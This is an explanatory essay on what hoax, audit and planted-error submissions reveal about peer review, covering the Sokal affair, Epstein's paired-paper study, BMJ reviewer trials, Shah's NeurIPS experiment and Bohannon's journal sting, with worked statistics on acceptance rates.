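# Hoax and audit submissions: what they show about peer review and machine-generated papers

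## What can a fake submission tell us about peer review?

In peer review, researchers assess a paper submitted in their field, and an editor or conference chair uses their assessments to decide whether to publish it. For decades people have sent fake, flawed or computer-written papers to journals and conferences to see whether they would be rejected. Some wanted to embarrass a journal or a whole discipline. Others wanted to measure how often reviewers miss mistakes. Since 2025, several groups have submitted papers written by AI systems to see whether they would be accepted. The results get a lot of attention, and commentators often draw stronger conclusions than the evidence supports. How much a fake paper reveals depends on where it was submitted, what was wrong with it, and whether there is anything to compare it with.

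### From submission to decision

At a journal, staff check that a manuscript follows the formatting rules, and an editor then judges whether its content suits the journal. The editor can reject it at this point without consulting anyone else. This is called desk rejection, and it is common. Bramley (2025), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, counted 44 desk rejections among the 122 clinical trials submitted to the medical journal *Anaesthesia* over nine months.

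If the paper survives, the editor invites reviewers, who are almost always unpaid. Two is the accepted minimum. Each reviewer writes a report listing major and minor problems, and the editor weighs the reports and decides (Drozdz and Ladomery, 2024, *The Peer Review Process*). Editors very rarely accept a paper outright. A favorable decision is usually a request for revisions, which the authors answer point by point, sometimes over several rounds. The published text of a hoax may therefore owe a good deal to the reviewers' suggestions.

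Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which review papers to a deadline. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted 24.52% of them, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). More than 20,000 reviewers worked under 1,663 area chairs, who read the reviews and recommended decisions. Authors may reply to reviewers but may not submit a revised paper during that exchange. Desk rejections are largely for breaking rules. The main-track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) lists broken anonymity, excess length and simultaneous submission elsewhere among the grounds.

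A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to such a conference, with its own organisers and reviewers. Many workshops are non-archival, meaning that an accepted paper does not count as a formal publication and its authors can still submit it to a main track or a journal. Because less is at stake, organisers usually review more lightly and accept a larger share of submissions. Acceptance at a NeurIPS workshop is therefore very different from acceptance at NeurIPS itself, though headlines tend not to distinguish them.

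Preprint servers, which post papers before or without peer review, are more lenient still. At arXiv, the largest of them, volunteer moderators quickly check submissions for subject and scholarly interest. If a submission looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and it goes online, as arXiv explains in *Volunteer Moderators*. SocArXiv, a server for social science, also moderates papers before posting them, but its *Moderation Policy* says this is not peer review. Moderators of arXiv's computer science section now want review articles and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere first, The Decoder reported, after AI tools made such papers easy to mass-produce. Ordinary research papers are exempt from this requirement, so a fake one that appears on a preprint server has passed only minimal checks.

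### What reviewers check and what they take on trust

In *Ten simple rules for writing a peer review*, Rahman and DeBlasio (2026) give reviewers a long list of questions, including whether the experiments answer the authors' question, whether the statistics are valid for this kind of study, whether someone else could repeat the work from the description, and whether the proofs are correct. Given enough time, a reviewer can address nearly all of these from the manuscript itself. The standard is lower in practice. For example, Rahman and DeBlasio want reviewers at least to skim the supplementary material, where authors often put experimental details, but NeurIPS tells its reviewers that they don't have to read it.

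Journals rarely require authors to hand over data or code, so even a specialist statistical reviewer cannot establish whether the authors ran their analysis correctly, as *Peer review of clinical and translational research manuscripts* points out. Reviewers also tend to assume that the works in a reference list exist. That assumption is less safe now, and NeurIPS warns authors that there have been many cases of citations invented by AI tools.

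The historian Melinda Baldwin, in an interview for The Scholarly Kitchen's *Fraud and Peer Review* (2022), argued that review "is not set up to detect fraud" because referees start by believing what authors report about their methods and results. After *The Lancet* published an invented study of painkillers and oral cancer, its editor, Richard Horton, said that review is good at spotting poor design but "it is not designed to pick up fabricated research" (quoted in Gallagher, *Fraud*).

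Several readers of the Baldwin interview disagreed. One, who works in research integrity, wrote that reviewers do catch manipulated images and fictional references, and editors added that they had seen reviewers expose fraud in cases that never became public. They have a point, because a fraud that reviewers stop leaves no published paper, and so the public record makes review look worse at catching fraud than it is. But a reviewer who never sees the data has little evidence to work with, and there are figures on how much difference that makes.

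Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle identified false data in 6 of 373 trials (2%) using only the manuscript and its summary figures, and in 67 of 153 (44%) using a spreadsheet of each patient's values. The two groups are not directly comparable, because Carlisle at first requested spreadsheets only for trials that already looked suspicious. "False" was also one editor's judgement. A fairer comparison is between all the trials before and after March 2019, when the journal began routinely asking for spreadsheets from the countries that submitted the most trials. The share in which Carlisle found false data rose from 4% to 29%. Carlisle had edited one trial through five revisions, and the journal had published it, before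 its spreadsheet was found to contain copied blocks of patients.

What a fake paper's acceptance shows about peer review depends on the paper's flaw. If the argument is absurd or the statistics are plainly wrong, the reviewers failed at their job. Acceptance of a competent paper with invented data mostly shows that reviewers trust authors, which was not in dispute.

### Hoaxes, audits and planted errors

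A hoax submission is a fake paper that its author plans to expose later, as an argument against a journal or a field. The famous example is a single article by the physicist Alan Sokal, published in 1996. An audit submission also deceives the gatekeepers (the editors, reviewers, chairs or moderators who decide what appears), but its purpose is measurement. The investigator decides in advance which papers will go to which venues and what will count as a result, then reports every outcome. Some investigators also use planted errors, which are deliberate mistakes in a paper, and count how many each reviewer notices. This count is more informative than the reviewer's verdict, since a reviewer may reject a paper for a trivial reason and miss everything that was wrong with it. Several medical journals have tested their own reviewers this way.

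Hoaxes and audits use overlapping methods, and an audit may well include papers with planted errors. But a hoaxer has more freedom to choose the easiest target, rewrite the paper after each rejection, stop at the first success, and keep quiet if there is none. Suppose a journal accepts 5% of the nonsense it receives, and 20 hoaxers each try it once (both figures are invented). The chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If one does, the public hears about the acceptance but not the 19 or so rejections.

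### Two error rates and a control

A journal's false acceptance rate is the share of unsound papers that it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of sound papers that it rejects. A hoax submission can provide evidence only about the false acceptance rate. A low false acceptance rate does not by itself show that a journal reviews well, because a journal could reduce it to zero by rejecting every paper.

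Suppose two journals each accept 50 out of 100 unsound papers. The first also accepts 90 out of 100 sound ones, while the second accepts only 50. Reviewers at the first journal distinguish good work from bad to a useful extent, and those at the second do no better than chance, but an investigator who submits only unsound papers will get the same results from both. To see the difference, the investigator needs a control, meaning a comparison submission or venue. Here the control is a set of sound papers of the same length, topic and polish. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of automated reviewers, uses clean copies of papers in this way to count false alarms.

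Claims about a field need a different kind of control. If journals in one discipline accept a fake, this might reflect the discipline or journals in general. Only sending equally good fakes to comparable journals in other disciplines could distinguish these explanations.

The false rejection rate also needs careful interpretation, because a high rate at a selective venue is partly the result of policy. A conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions will deliberately reject many sound papers that reviewers find unoriginal or minor.

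### How little one acceptance proves

If someone sends one fake paper to one journal and the journal accepts it, that result rules out almost none of the possible values for the share of such papers the journal would accept in the long run. The standard "exact" method includes every acceptance rate under which a result at least this extreme would have a probability of 2.5% or more in either direction. With a single attempt, the probability of an acceptance is the acceptance rate itself, so the 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 100%.

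More attempts narrow the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate, though slowly. Five acceptances in five attempts give an interval from about 48% to 100%, ten in ten give about 69% to 100%, and 50 in 100 give roughly 40% to 60%. These intervals assume that the attempts are independent and share one underlying rate, which is doubtful when a hoaxer sends different papers to different journals and learns from each reply.

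Luck plays a large part in whether even honest papers are accepted. In 2021 NeurIPS had a second, independent committee judge some of its submissions, and the two committees disagreed on 23% of them, according to *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026). That was enough to change about half of the accepted list. If each committee accepts around 25 papers in 100 and they disagree on 23, the second would have rejected 11 or 12 of the first committee's 25. A fake that is accepted once might therefore have been rejected by other reviewers.

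Undecided submissions also make the acceptance rate uncertain. Suppose an investigator sends out 30 fakes and has to stop when editors have accepted 9, rejected 9 and not yet decided on 12. The acceptance rate is 30% of all submissions but 50% of decided ones, and the final figure could have been anywhere from 30% to 70%. The 12 may not have split like the rest, because rejections tend to arrive sooner. A desk rejection can take days, while an acceptance often takes months of revision. Resubmission also makes the rate ambiguous. If three journals reject a paper and a fourth accepts it, that is one success out of one paper or one out of four submissions, and investigators should specify which they are counting.

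### The same reviewers with a different intake

Even a perfectly measured false acceptance rate is not enough to work out how much of what a journal publishes is unsound, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of unsound papers among all submissions.

Take an invented journal whose reviewers accept 30% of unsound papers and 40% of sound ones, and give it 1,000 submissions:

| | 20% of submissions unsound | 60% of submissions unsound |
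|---|---|---|
| Unsound papers accepted | 60 of 200 | 180 of 600 |
| Sound papers accepted | 320 of 800 | 160 of 400 |
| Total accepted | 380 | 340 |
| Unsound share of accepted papers | about 16% | about 53% |

Only the intake has changed, not the reviewers. The journal's overall acceptance rate has fallen only from 38% to 34%, so an editor watching that figure would see little cause for alarm even though more than half of the published papers were unsound. If *b* is the base rate of unsound submissions, *u* the acceptance rate for unsound papers and *s* the rate for sound ones, the unsound share of published papers is *bu* / (*bu* + (1 − *b*)*s*). Acceptance multiplies the odds that a paper is unsound by *u*/*s*, which is 0.75 here. If *u* and *s* are equal, acceptance carries no information about soundness.

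*The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) models review along these lines, as a screen with two error rates, and treats a surge of AI-written papers as a drop in the quality of submissions. The number of submissions has grown. AAAI, another large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 for 2026, about double the year before, according to Verma (2026) in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* Submissions to ICML, a third, rose from 12,107 in 2025 to 24,371 in 2026, according to figures cited in *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026). These counts don't measure what share of the papers is unsound, and that share could have stayed the same while the totals doubled.

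Sorting papers into sound and unsound is also a simplification. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) adds papers that are technically valid and polished but of negligible significance. They would pass a check for errors, yet they still take up reviewers' time. In that model, the average time in review is 1/(*μ* − *M*), where *μ* is the number of papers reviewers can handle in a period and *M* is the number that arrive. If reviewers can handle 100 papers a month, a rise in arrivals from 90 to 98 makes the average time in review five times as long.

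The example above assumes that reviewers' error rates stay fixed, which is probably too optimistic. The NeurIPS chairs wrote that growth had made their process noisier in 2025, partly because they had to recruit more area chairs who were new to the role at NeurIPS.

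## What did the Sokal affair show?

Late in 1994 Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, sent an article titled "Transgressing the Boundaries: Toward a Transformative Hermeneutics of Quantum Gravity" to *Social Text*, an American journal of cultural studies. The editors published it in the spring of 1996, and about three weeks later Sokal announced that it was a parody. Newspapers across the United States and Britain carried the story, and many commentators took it as proof that whole areas of the humanities had lost their standards. In *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, Sokal called the hoax a "modest (though admittedly uncontrolled) experiment".

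### What Sokal wrote

Quantum gravity is physicists' unfinished attempt to combine quantum mechanics with Einstein's general theory of relativity. Sokal pretended to believe that it had done away with objective reality, and that this was good for progressive politics. In the second paragraph he declared, without argument, that physical reality is "at bottom a social and linguistic construct". By the end he called for an "emancipatory mathematics".

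Some of the nonsense takes very little mathematics to detect. Sokal wrote that, because of relativity, people now saw "the pi of Euclid and the G of Newton" in "their ineluctable historicity", meaning as products of their time. But mathematicians define pi, so no discovery in physics can change it. G, which sets the strength of gravity, is a constant in both Newton's equations and Einstein's. In *Sokal's Hoax*, the Nobel-winning physicist Steven Weinberg (1996) called the passage absurd.

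Another joke puns on "equality" and "choice". Under the axiom of equality in set theory, two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. Under the axiom of choice, for any collection of nonempty sets that don't overlap, there is a set containing exactly one member of each. Sokal compared mathematicians content with these axioms to liberal feminists content with legal equality and being "pro-choice". He traced the axiom of equality to set theory's "nineteenth-century liberal origins".

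Other errors are harder for an outsider to see. Sokal described the gravitational field in quantum gravity as "a noncommuting (and hence nonlinear) operator". Two operations fail to commute when their order changes the result, as with rotations of an object around different axes. Noncommuting operations can still be linear, and Weinberg noted that quantum mechanics deals with things that are both. Sokal was teasing critics for whom "linear" had come to mean unimaginative.

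The parts of the hoax that Sokal found funniest were quotations from other writers. *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove* (Sokal, 1997) explains that he collected the silliest statements about physics and mathematics he could find by prominent French and American intellectuals, then invented an argument that connected and praised them. One was a remark by the philosopher Jacques Derrida: "The Einsteinian constant is not a constant, is not a center". Weinberg had no idea what it was intended to mean. The quotations were accurate, and the works cited in the footnotes were real.

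### How the article got into print

*Social Text* did not use outside reviewers; the editorial collective that ran the journal judged submissions itself. Co-editor Andrew Ross wrote in a statement of May 7, 1996, that the editors had thought the article "a little hokey" from the start. He said they assumed that a physicist was sincerely looking to postmodern philosophy for support, and thought the piece might interest readers as an example of that tendency, whatever its scholarly worth. Windward (1996) forwarded the statement to an academic mailing list in *Re: Sokal article*.

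The editors asked Sokal to cut much of the philosophical speculation and most of the footnotes. He resisted, saying that scientists expected extensive documentation. The editors considered him a "difficult, uncooperative author" and made no decision on the article. Some months later they planned a special issue on the "Science Wars", a dispute about whether scholars who study science as a social activity were undermining it. The issue was a response to *Higher Superstition*, a 1994 book by Paul Gross and Norman Levitt that attacked such scholars and had also given Sokal the idea for his hoax. The editors thought his article suited the issue and printed it without the cuts.

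*Sokal's Reply to Social Text Editorial* disputed parts of this chronology, citing letters and emails Sokal had kept, but did not specify which parts. Almost thirty years later, Ross's co-editor, Bruce Robbins, recalled in *Belittled Magazine* that the article got only four readings, all of them positive. Stanley Aronowitz, a founder of the journal whom Sokal had mentioned nineteen times, pushed harder for it than anyone else in the collective.

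### Why did the editors accept it?

Sokal revealed the hoax in *Lingua Franca*, a magazine about academic life. He said he had been testing his suspicion that a leading journal of cultural studies would publish an article "liberally salted with nonsense" if it sounded good and flattered the editors' ideological preconceptions.

One acceptance shows that the editors could publish such an article, but Sokal's hypothesis also offers a reason why they would. Testing it would take at least four equally nonsensical versions: one impressive and flattering to the editors' politics, one impressive but hostile to their politics, one flattering but clumsy, and one neither impressive nor flattering. If editors accepted the flattering versions and rejected the hostile ones, that would support his explanation. Sokal sent one version to one journal. It was accepted, as he predicted, but a journal that printed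 almost anything, whatever its politics, would probably have accepted it too.

The editors' account suggests another explanation, that Sokal's credentials impressed them. Ross wrote that they would have rejected the article as sophomoric or outdated if a humanist or social scientist had sent it. Robbins called Sokal a "conveniently credentialed ally", and Sokal later quoted the phrase as a candid admission. Some experimental evidence also suggests that credentials helped. In 2009 the sociologist Robb Willer had undergraduates read Sokal's article, telling some that another student had written it and others that a famous academic had. Students who thought a famous academic had written it rated it higher for quality and intelligibility.

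If Ross was right, half of the hypothesis fails, because the article did not sound good to the people who accepted it. Sokal replied that the editors' explanations, if true, "may be more damning than the incident itself". This seems fair, since knowingly publishing a poor article because its author is on your side is hardly better than being fooled by it. The literary scholar Franco Moretti made a similar point in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), a forum on the affair. In his paraphrase, the editors published Sokal because he said they were interesting. That is a form of flattery, so the second half of the hypothesis holds up better than the first. Still, Ross was writing after the exposure, when the editors had good reason to deny having admired the article, and his account doesn't fit very well with Robbins's memory of four positive readings.

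Robbins and Ross published a joint reply in the same forum. They defended their decision by saying that *Social Text* was a journal of opinion without referees, and that the article had interested them as a symptom of how physicists read philosophy. They said that learning it was a parody did not much change that interest. One of the editors suspected that Sokal had meant every word and had since lost his nerve. The collective then declined to print an "Afterword" in which Sokal explained himself. According to Robbins, who was alone in wanting to publish it, the argument took two three-hour meetings. Sokal's own list, *Papers by Alan Sokal on the "Social Text Affair"*, says he was told that the piece did not meet the journal's intellectual standards. It appeared in *Dissent* instead.

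The absence of referees is a weak excuse for the editors, who could have consulted a physicist. One of them, Ross, worked at New York University, as Sokal did. But because no peer review took place, the hoax is evidence about a few editors' judgement, not about failures by reviewers.

Stanley Fish, the head of the press that published *Social Text*, objected in *The New York Times* that scholarship depends on trust and that Sokal had abused it. The philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel answered in the Lingua Franca forum that trust was irrelevant, because Sokal had reported no experiment for a referee to take on faith and the quality of his argument was "fully open to view". They were right, since the editors could have noticed that his conclusions did not follow without doubting his honesty.

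In *The Science Wars Redux*, Michael Bérubé offered a partial excuse. He pointed out that physicists often say bizarre things about the world and general readers have come to expect it, so an editor with no training in physics might reasonably hesitate to dismiss a physicist's strange claim. That explains why nobody in the collective laughed at the passage on noncommuting operators, but it is also the best reason they should have sent the article to someone who knew enough physics to see that the passage was absurd.

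### One journal or a whole field?

In May 1996 Sokal made a broad claim for his result, writing that it demonstrated, "at the very least", that some fashionable sectors of the American academic left had been getting intellectually lazy. He also called his article an extremely modest example of a well-established genre.

By April 1997 Sokal was much more careful. In his view, publication proved only that "the editors of one rather marginal journal" had neglected their duty by publishing an article on quantum physics that they admitted they could not understand. He did not think it proved that cultural studies or the sociology of science was nonsense, or that standards in those fields were generally lax. The previous year, however, he had introduced the same journal as a leading one and named prominent figures associated with it. A lapse at a leading journal would be somewhat better evidence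 about the field than a lapse at a marginal one, but a single journal chosen by the hoaxer is poor evidence either way.

Sokal relied on the quotations for his criticism of the field. One of his favorite examples was an essay on relativity by the sociologist Bruno Latour in *Social Studies of Science*. Latour thought that Einstein's theory needed at least three frames of reference, but physicists can convert measurements between any two. Such passages are stronger evidence about a field than the acceptance of a parody, because their authors meant them and anyone can look them up. Sokal could have made the same case without deception in an ordinary critical article, and he later made it with Jean Bricmont in the book *Fashionable Nonsense*.

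The quotations are also limited as evidence because Sokal went looking for the silliest ones. They show that some well-known intellectuals wrote nonsense about physics, but not how common this was, just as a collection of the worst statistical errors in medicine would not reveal the error rate. Derrida's remark was an improvised reply at a symposium in 1966, so it is weak evidence even about his own books.

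Weinberg came to think that the quotations justified a broader conclusion, though he had doubts at first. He imagined an economist working for a union who sent the *National Review* an argument against raising the minimum wage, believing it to be false. Its publication might prove nothing, because the argument could still be a good one. Reading Sokal's article changed his mind, mainly because of the mistakes in the passages Sokal had quoted from others. To Weinberg, these suggested a problem with the standards of "a larger intellectual community" as well as with one journal's editing. He thought the satire was at its best where Sokal jumped from correct physics to political conclusions without any reasoning, while showing that real authors did the same.

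Weinberg defended Sokal but conceded two points. Physicists had encouraged some of this themselves, and Sokal could quote dreadful philosophical remarks by Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics. More awkwardly for Sokal, most of his targets denied doubting that an external world exists, and Weinberg saw no use in satirizing views that an opponent denies holding. Boghossian and Nagel disagreed, saying that many texts did advocate the radical view.

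It is also unclear what field the hoax tested. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner, in remarks published in Physics Today's *Commentators reexamine physicist Alan Sokal’s purposeful 1996 parody paper* (2017), complained that Sokal had lumped together people who often had different outlooks and disciplines, and who published in different places. We would learn little about the standards of, say, historians of science from a result at *Social Text*. Sullivan, in a commentary for the American Mathematical Society, thought the hoax left open whether the field was bunk or Sokal had merely tricked some editors, and called for further study. The grievance studies project later sent more fakes to more journals. A better-designed test of editors had already taken place in social work, some years before Sokal's hoax.

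### Epstein's two versions of one paper

In the 1980s William Epstein, a consultant in social policy, wanted to know whether social work journals favored papers that made social work look effective. He wrote two versions of a paper about an invented study in which a social worker tried to help a child with asthma. The versions were identical except that the intervention worked in one and didn't work in the other. Epstein sent the positive version to half of a group of 146 journals in social work and related disciplines, and the negative version to the other half, according to Serebnick (1991) in *Identifying Unethical Practices in Journal Publishing*.

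Each version acted as a control for the other. The data were equally fake in both, so it did not matter that they were fake or that no reviewer could have known. The journals' strictness did not matter much either. If they accepted the positive version more often than the other, by more than chance would explain, the study's result must have influenced them.

Epstein also sent both versions to journals outside social work as a control, in case reviewers in any field prefer studies that find an effect.

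Reviewers of the positive version were more likely to accept it. Epstein called the numerical evidence of bias tentative, and the study's size helps explain why. Even if all 146 journals had reached a decision, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups of 73 could have been as wide as 16 percentage points in either direction. The margin for the social work journals alone would have been wider, because they were only some of the 146. Epstein was more confident in his judgment of the referees' reports. Few of those from social work journals seemed to him knowledgeable or objective, and the best came from other disciplines.

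Two other experiments make it quite likely that reviewers generally prefer positive results. Serebnick describes a 1977 study by Michael Mahoney, who sent 75 reviewers for a psychology journal manuscripts that were identical except for the direction of the data. They rated the versions that supported popular theories significantly higher. In 2010 Emerson and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 210 reviewers at two orthopedic journals, using two versions of a paper that differed only in the main finding. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) reports that reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version. They also found more errors in the version that reported no difference, and gave its methods lower marks. So Epstein probably detected a real bias, but loyalty to social work may not have been its main cause.

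Epstein did not let the fake papers go to print. The National Association of Social Workers, of which he was a member, still had to decide whether to discipline him for deceiving the editors and studying them without their informed consent. In December 1988 a board of the association found that he had violated both relevant sections of its code of ethics. Epstein appealed, and the executive committee of the association's directors decided that the case was a "disagreement about proper research methodology" and exonerated him. Some commentators suspected that the charges had more to do with the outrage of the editors he had fooled than with ethics. Mahoney, who had been through something similar, said that three editors had tried to have him fired or denied tenure.

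### Hilgartner's comparison

Epstein published his results in 1990 in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*. Seven years later Hilgartner used the same journal to set the two experiments side by side, in *The Sokal Affair in Context* (1997). Hilgartner compared their questions, methods, ethics and reception, and argued that people had badly misread the Sokal affair by looking at it in isolation. The main differences are these:

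| | Sokal | Epstein |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Would a journal print nonsense that sounded good and flattered its editors? | Do social work journals favor papers in which social work succeeds? |
| Submissions | One article to one journal | Two versions of a paper to 146 journals |
| Comparison | None | Opposite results, and journals outside social work |
| Deception | An argument the author did not believe | An invented study with invented data |
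| Publication | Printed, then exposed about three weeks later | Never printed as genuine |
| Reception | Worldwide publicity, much of it admiring | Ethics charges and little interest in the findings |

Hilgartner was right about method. Epstein's design could have produced evidence against his hypothesis, such as equal acceptance of the two versions. But if *Social Text* had rejected Sokal's article, probably no one would have taken the rejection as evidence of high standards in cultural studies.

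The ethical comparison is closer. Epstein took up the time of editors and referees at many journals and made up data, but he protected readers by stopping before publication. Sokal deceived the editors of only one journal and invented no sources, but he let the article reach readers who took it as genuine. These differences do not clearly explain why Epstein was the one to face charges. The reason may be partly that he belonged to the profession he was testing, so its association could apply its code of ethics to him, whereas Sokal was a physicist criticizing cultural studies.

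Hilgartner suggested that people may demand less evidence, and worry less about ethics, when someone attacks a target they already dislike. On this explanation, many journalists and scientists did not ask Sokal for a control because they were ready to believe the worst of postmodern theory. In effect, Hilgartner accused Sokal's audience of the bias that Epstein had looked for in reviewers.

This is plausible, and the experiments by Mahoney and by Emerson and colleagues show that reviewers, at least, judge the same methods differently according to the result. But Hilgartner's explanation of the two receptions rests on two cases that differ in many other ways. Sokal's article was funny, attacked famous people, and came out in the middle of a public quarrel. Epstein's findings were statistical and, by his own description, tentative. These differences might account for most of the gap in publicity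 even if audiences were fair. Serebnick notes that national newspapers did report Epstein's case, though according to The Manitoban's *Time's arrow* (2014) the interest was in whether he had behaved ethically, not in what he had found. To test Hilgartner's idea properly, one would have to describe the same hoax to different audiences and change only the target.

Hilgartner also argued that Sokal had unwittingly endorsed a central line of research in science studies. If an author's credentials and allegiances helped a bad article into print, then social factors influence what scholars publish, as sociologists of science had been saying. But Sokal had already openly accepted much of this. In his April 1997 essay, he listed the influence of prestige, funding and prevailing attitudes on scientific research among the proper subjects for sociologists. He objected to drawing conclusions about whether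 a claim is true from how people come to accept it, and neither his experiment nor Epstein's was designed to settle that dispute.

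## How much do reviewers miss when someone counts?

Sokal tested a single set of editors, and Epstein compared how journals treated two versions of one paper. Neither set out to measure how many of a paper's mistakes a typical reviewer notices. Researchers can measure that by planting errors in a paper and having enough people review it. The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, has used planted errors twice to test its own reviewers, and Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has used them at leading AI conferences. Other investigators have counted decisions on whole papers, which is easier but leaves the cause more open to dispute.

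### Twelve articles sent back to the same journals

The psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted 12 articles to the American psychology journals that had published them 18 to 32 months earlier, one to each journal, and reported the results in *Peer-Review Practices of Psychological Journals* (1982). They replaced the real authors, who worked in prestigious departments, with invented ones at invented institutions, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and made small changes to the titles, abstracts and opening paragraphs. The journals let reviewers see authors' names and normally rejected about 80% of submissions.

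Three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed that the article they were handling had already been published, which stopped three of the articles. The other nine went through review, and the journals rejected eight of them. Sixteen of the 18 reviewers recommended rejection, often for "serious methodological flaws".

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the article with dozens of commentaries. Some commentators objected that the design could not establish the obvious explanation, that reviewers look down on authors from places they have never heard of. Peters and Ceci had not resubmitted any articles under the original names and affiliations. If they had, and the journals had accepted most of those, prestige would have been the likely explanation. As it is, the reviewers might have rejected the articles whoever had written them.

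That possibility is worth taking seriously because a journal that rejects 80% of submissions, and treats nine resubmitted articles like any others, has about a 44% chance of rejecting at least eight of them. The result is therefore roughly what one would expect if the first acceptance had no bearing on the second decision. That would count against the reliability of review, but it would not be evidence of bias. The articles had also aged, so a reviewer who failed to recognize the text might still have known the finding and thought it stale.

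It is also hard to say which reviewers were wrong about the flaws. The first reviewers may have missed or forgiven real flaws, or the second may have raised false alarms. Peters and Ceci had no independent list of what was wrong with each article, so they could not count either kind of mistake.

### Planted errors at the *BMJ*

Fiona Godlee and colleagues (1998) did have such a list. They took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. They mainly wanted to find out whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports, so they randomly assigned the reviewers to groups that differed in these respects.

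Reports were returned by 221 reviewers (53%), who commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed that number significantly. Reviewers who knew they were in a study were not significantly better at finding the weaknesses than a group who did not know, which suggests that people do not review much more carefully just because someone is testing them.

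The larger experiment began as a trial of training for reviewers. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analyzed data from 607 *BMJ* reviewers whom they had randomly assigned to a workshop, a self-teaching package or no training. Over the following months, the reviewers received three papers reporting randomized trials, in which patients are allocated to treatments by chance. The papers were genuine, but the investigators had added nine major and five minor errors to each. They had also removed anything that identified the authors, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. Between 418 and 522 reviewers reported on each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

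Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. They found an average of 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. That is 29% to 33% of the errors, slightly more than the 25% in Godlee's study, but the papers and errors were different, so the comparison means little.

Reviewers caught biased randomization, meaning that the method of allocating patients to treatments was not really random, more often than any other error. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. This difference makes sense, because biased randomization can undermine a whole trial, and a reviewer who notices it has little reason to recommend publication. But a reviewer who has found one good reason to reject a paper may not bother to write down the other eight, so the averages probably understate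 how much reviewers could have found if asked for a complete list.

I would not lean too heavily on that excuse, though.

 

*Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes another test with a fictitious manuscript, in which 68% of reviewers did not realize that the results failed to support the conclusions. A reviewer who noticed this fault would surely mention it.

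Training helped briefly. On the second paper, the two trained groups found averages of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Six months after the training, there was no longer evidence of a benefit, according to a summary by ASAPbio, an organization that promotes openness in scientific publishing. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. They spent about 117 minutes per paper, not noticeably longer than the 109 minutes untrained reviewers spent, according to a meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. That analysis pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on report quality, though the trials varied considerably. A later review of ten studies by Cochrane, which summarizes medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve the detection of errors.

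### One error at a time

If a paper has nine major errors, a reviewer can miss most of them and still reach the right verdict. That was harder in an experiment Shah's team ran between 2022 and 2024. The team created a paper and three variants of it, each with one major error in something the paper claimed as a key contribution. The errors were in the main text, so reviewers didn't need to read an appendix to find them. The program chairs cooperated, and an institutional review board (IRB), the university committee that approves research on human subjects, approved the experiment beforehand. The variants drew 79 reviews, according to Shah's slides in NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025).

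The detailed counts come from a student newspaper's report of a talk, *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity* (Makkuni, 2025). Makkuni wrote that 54 reviewers made no comment on the part containing the error, 19 thought that part was sound, and one questioned it. That makes 74 reviewers, not 79. Makkuni also attributed these counts to the variant with the most blatant error, but that would leave only five reviews for the other two variants, which seems unlikely. The counts probably cover all three. If so, between one and six of the 79 reviewers (at most about 8%) questioned the error, depending on how many of the five missing reviewers did.

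Either figure is far below the *BMJ*'s. The 19 reviewers who vouched for the faulty part are more worrying than the 54 who ignored it, since an area chair could have taken their comments as evidence that someone had checked it. But Shah's slides rightly list generalizability as an important limitation. We can learn a fair amount from the 79 reviews about three particular errors in one paper, but much less about errors in AI papers generally. Three other errors might have been easier to spot. AI reviewers have done better on planted errors of other kinds. The best system that Litvak (2026) tried in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* caught 71 of 100 in psychology papers.

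### Bohannon's 304 journals

The journalist John Bohannon tested journals rather than reviewers. Between January and August 2013 he submitted fake papers to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read, all of them from publishers that charged authors a fee. *Science* published the results that October as *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*

Bohannon wrote a program that filled in a template: molecule X, from lichen species Y, inhibits the growth of cancer cell Z. The names changed from paper to paper, but the data, conclusions and flaws stayed the same. A reader could see the flaws without the raw data. Each paper claimed, for example, that larger doses had larger effects, but its graph showed the same effect at every dose. The treated cells had also received a lot of alcohol, which kills cells, and the untreated ones had not.

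By the time Bohannon went public, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Another 20 were still reviewing it, and 29 had not responded. This is why his acceptance rate appears both as about half and as about 60%:

| Journals counted | Number | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All that received the paper | 304 | 52% |
| Without the 29 that did not respond | 275 | 57% |
| Those that reached a decision | 255 | 62% |
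| Those that showed any sign of reviewing | 106 | about 70% |

The third row is the most natural choice for measuring what these journals decide, because a journal with an abandoned website has not accepted or rejected anything. The 20 undecided journals could not have changed the acceptance rate much. Even if all of them had accepted the paper, the rate among journals that responded would have been 64%.

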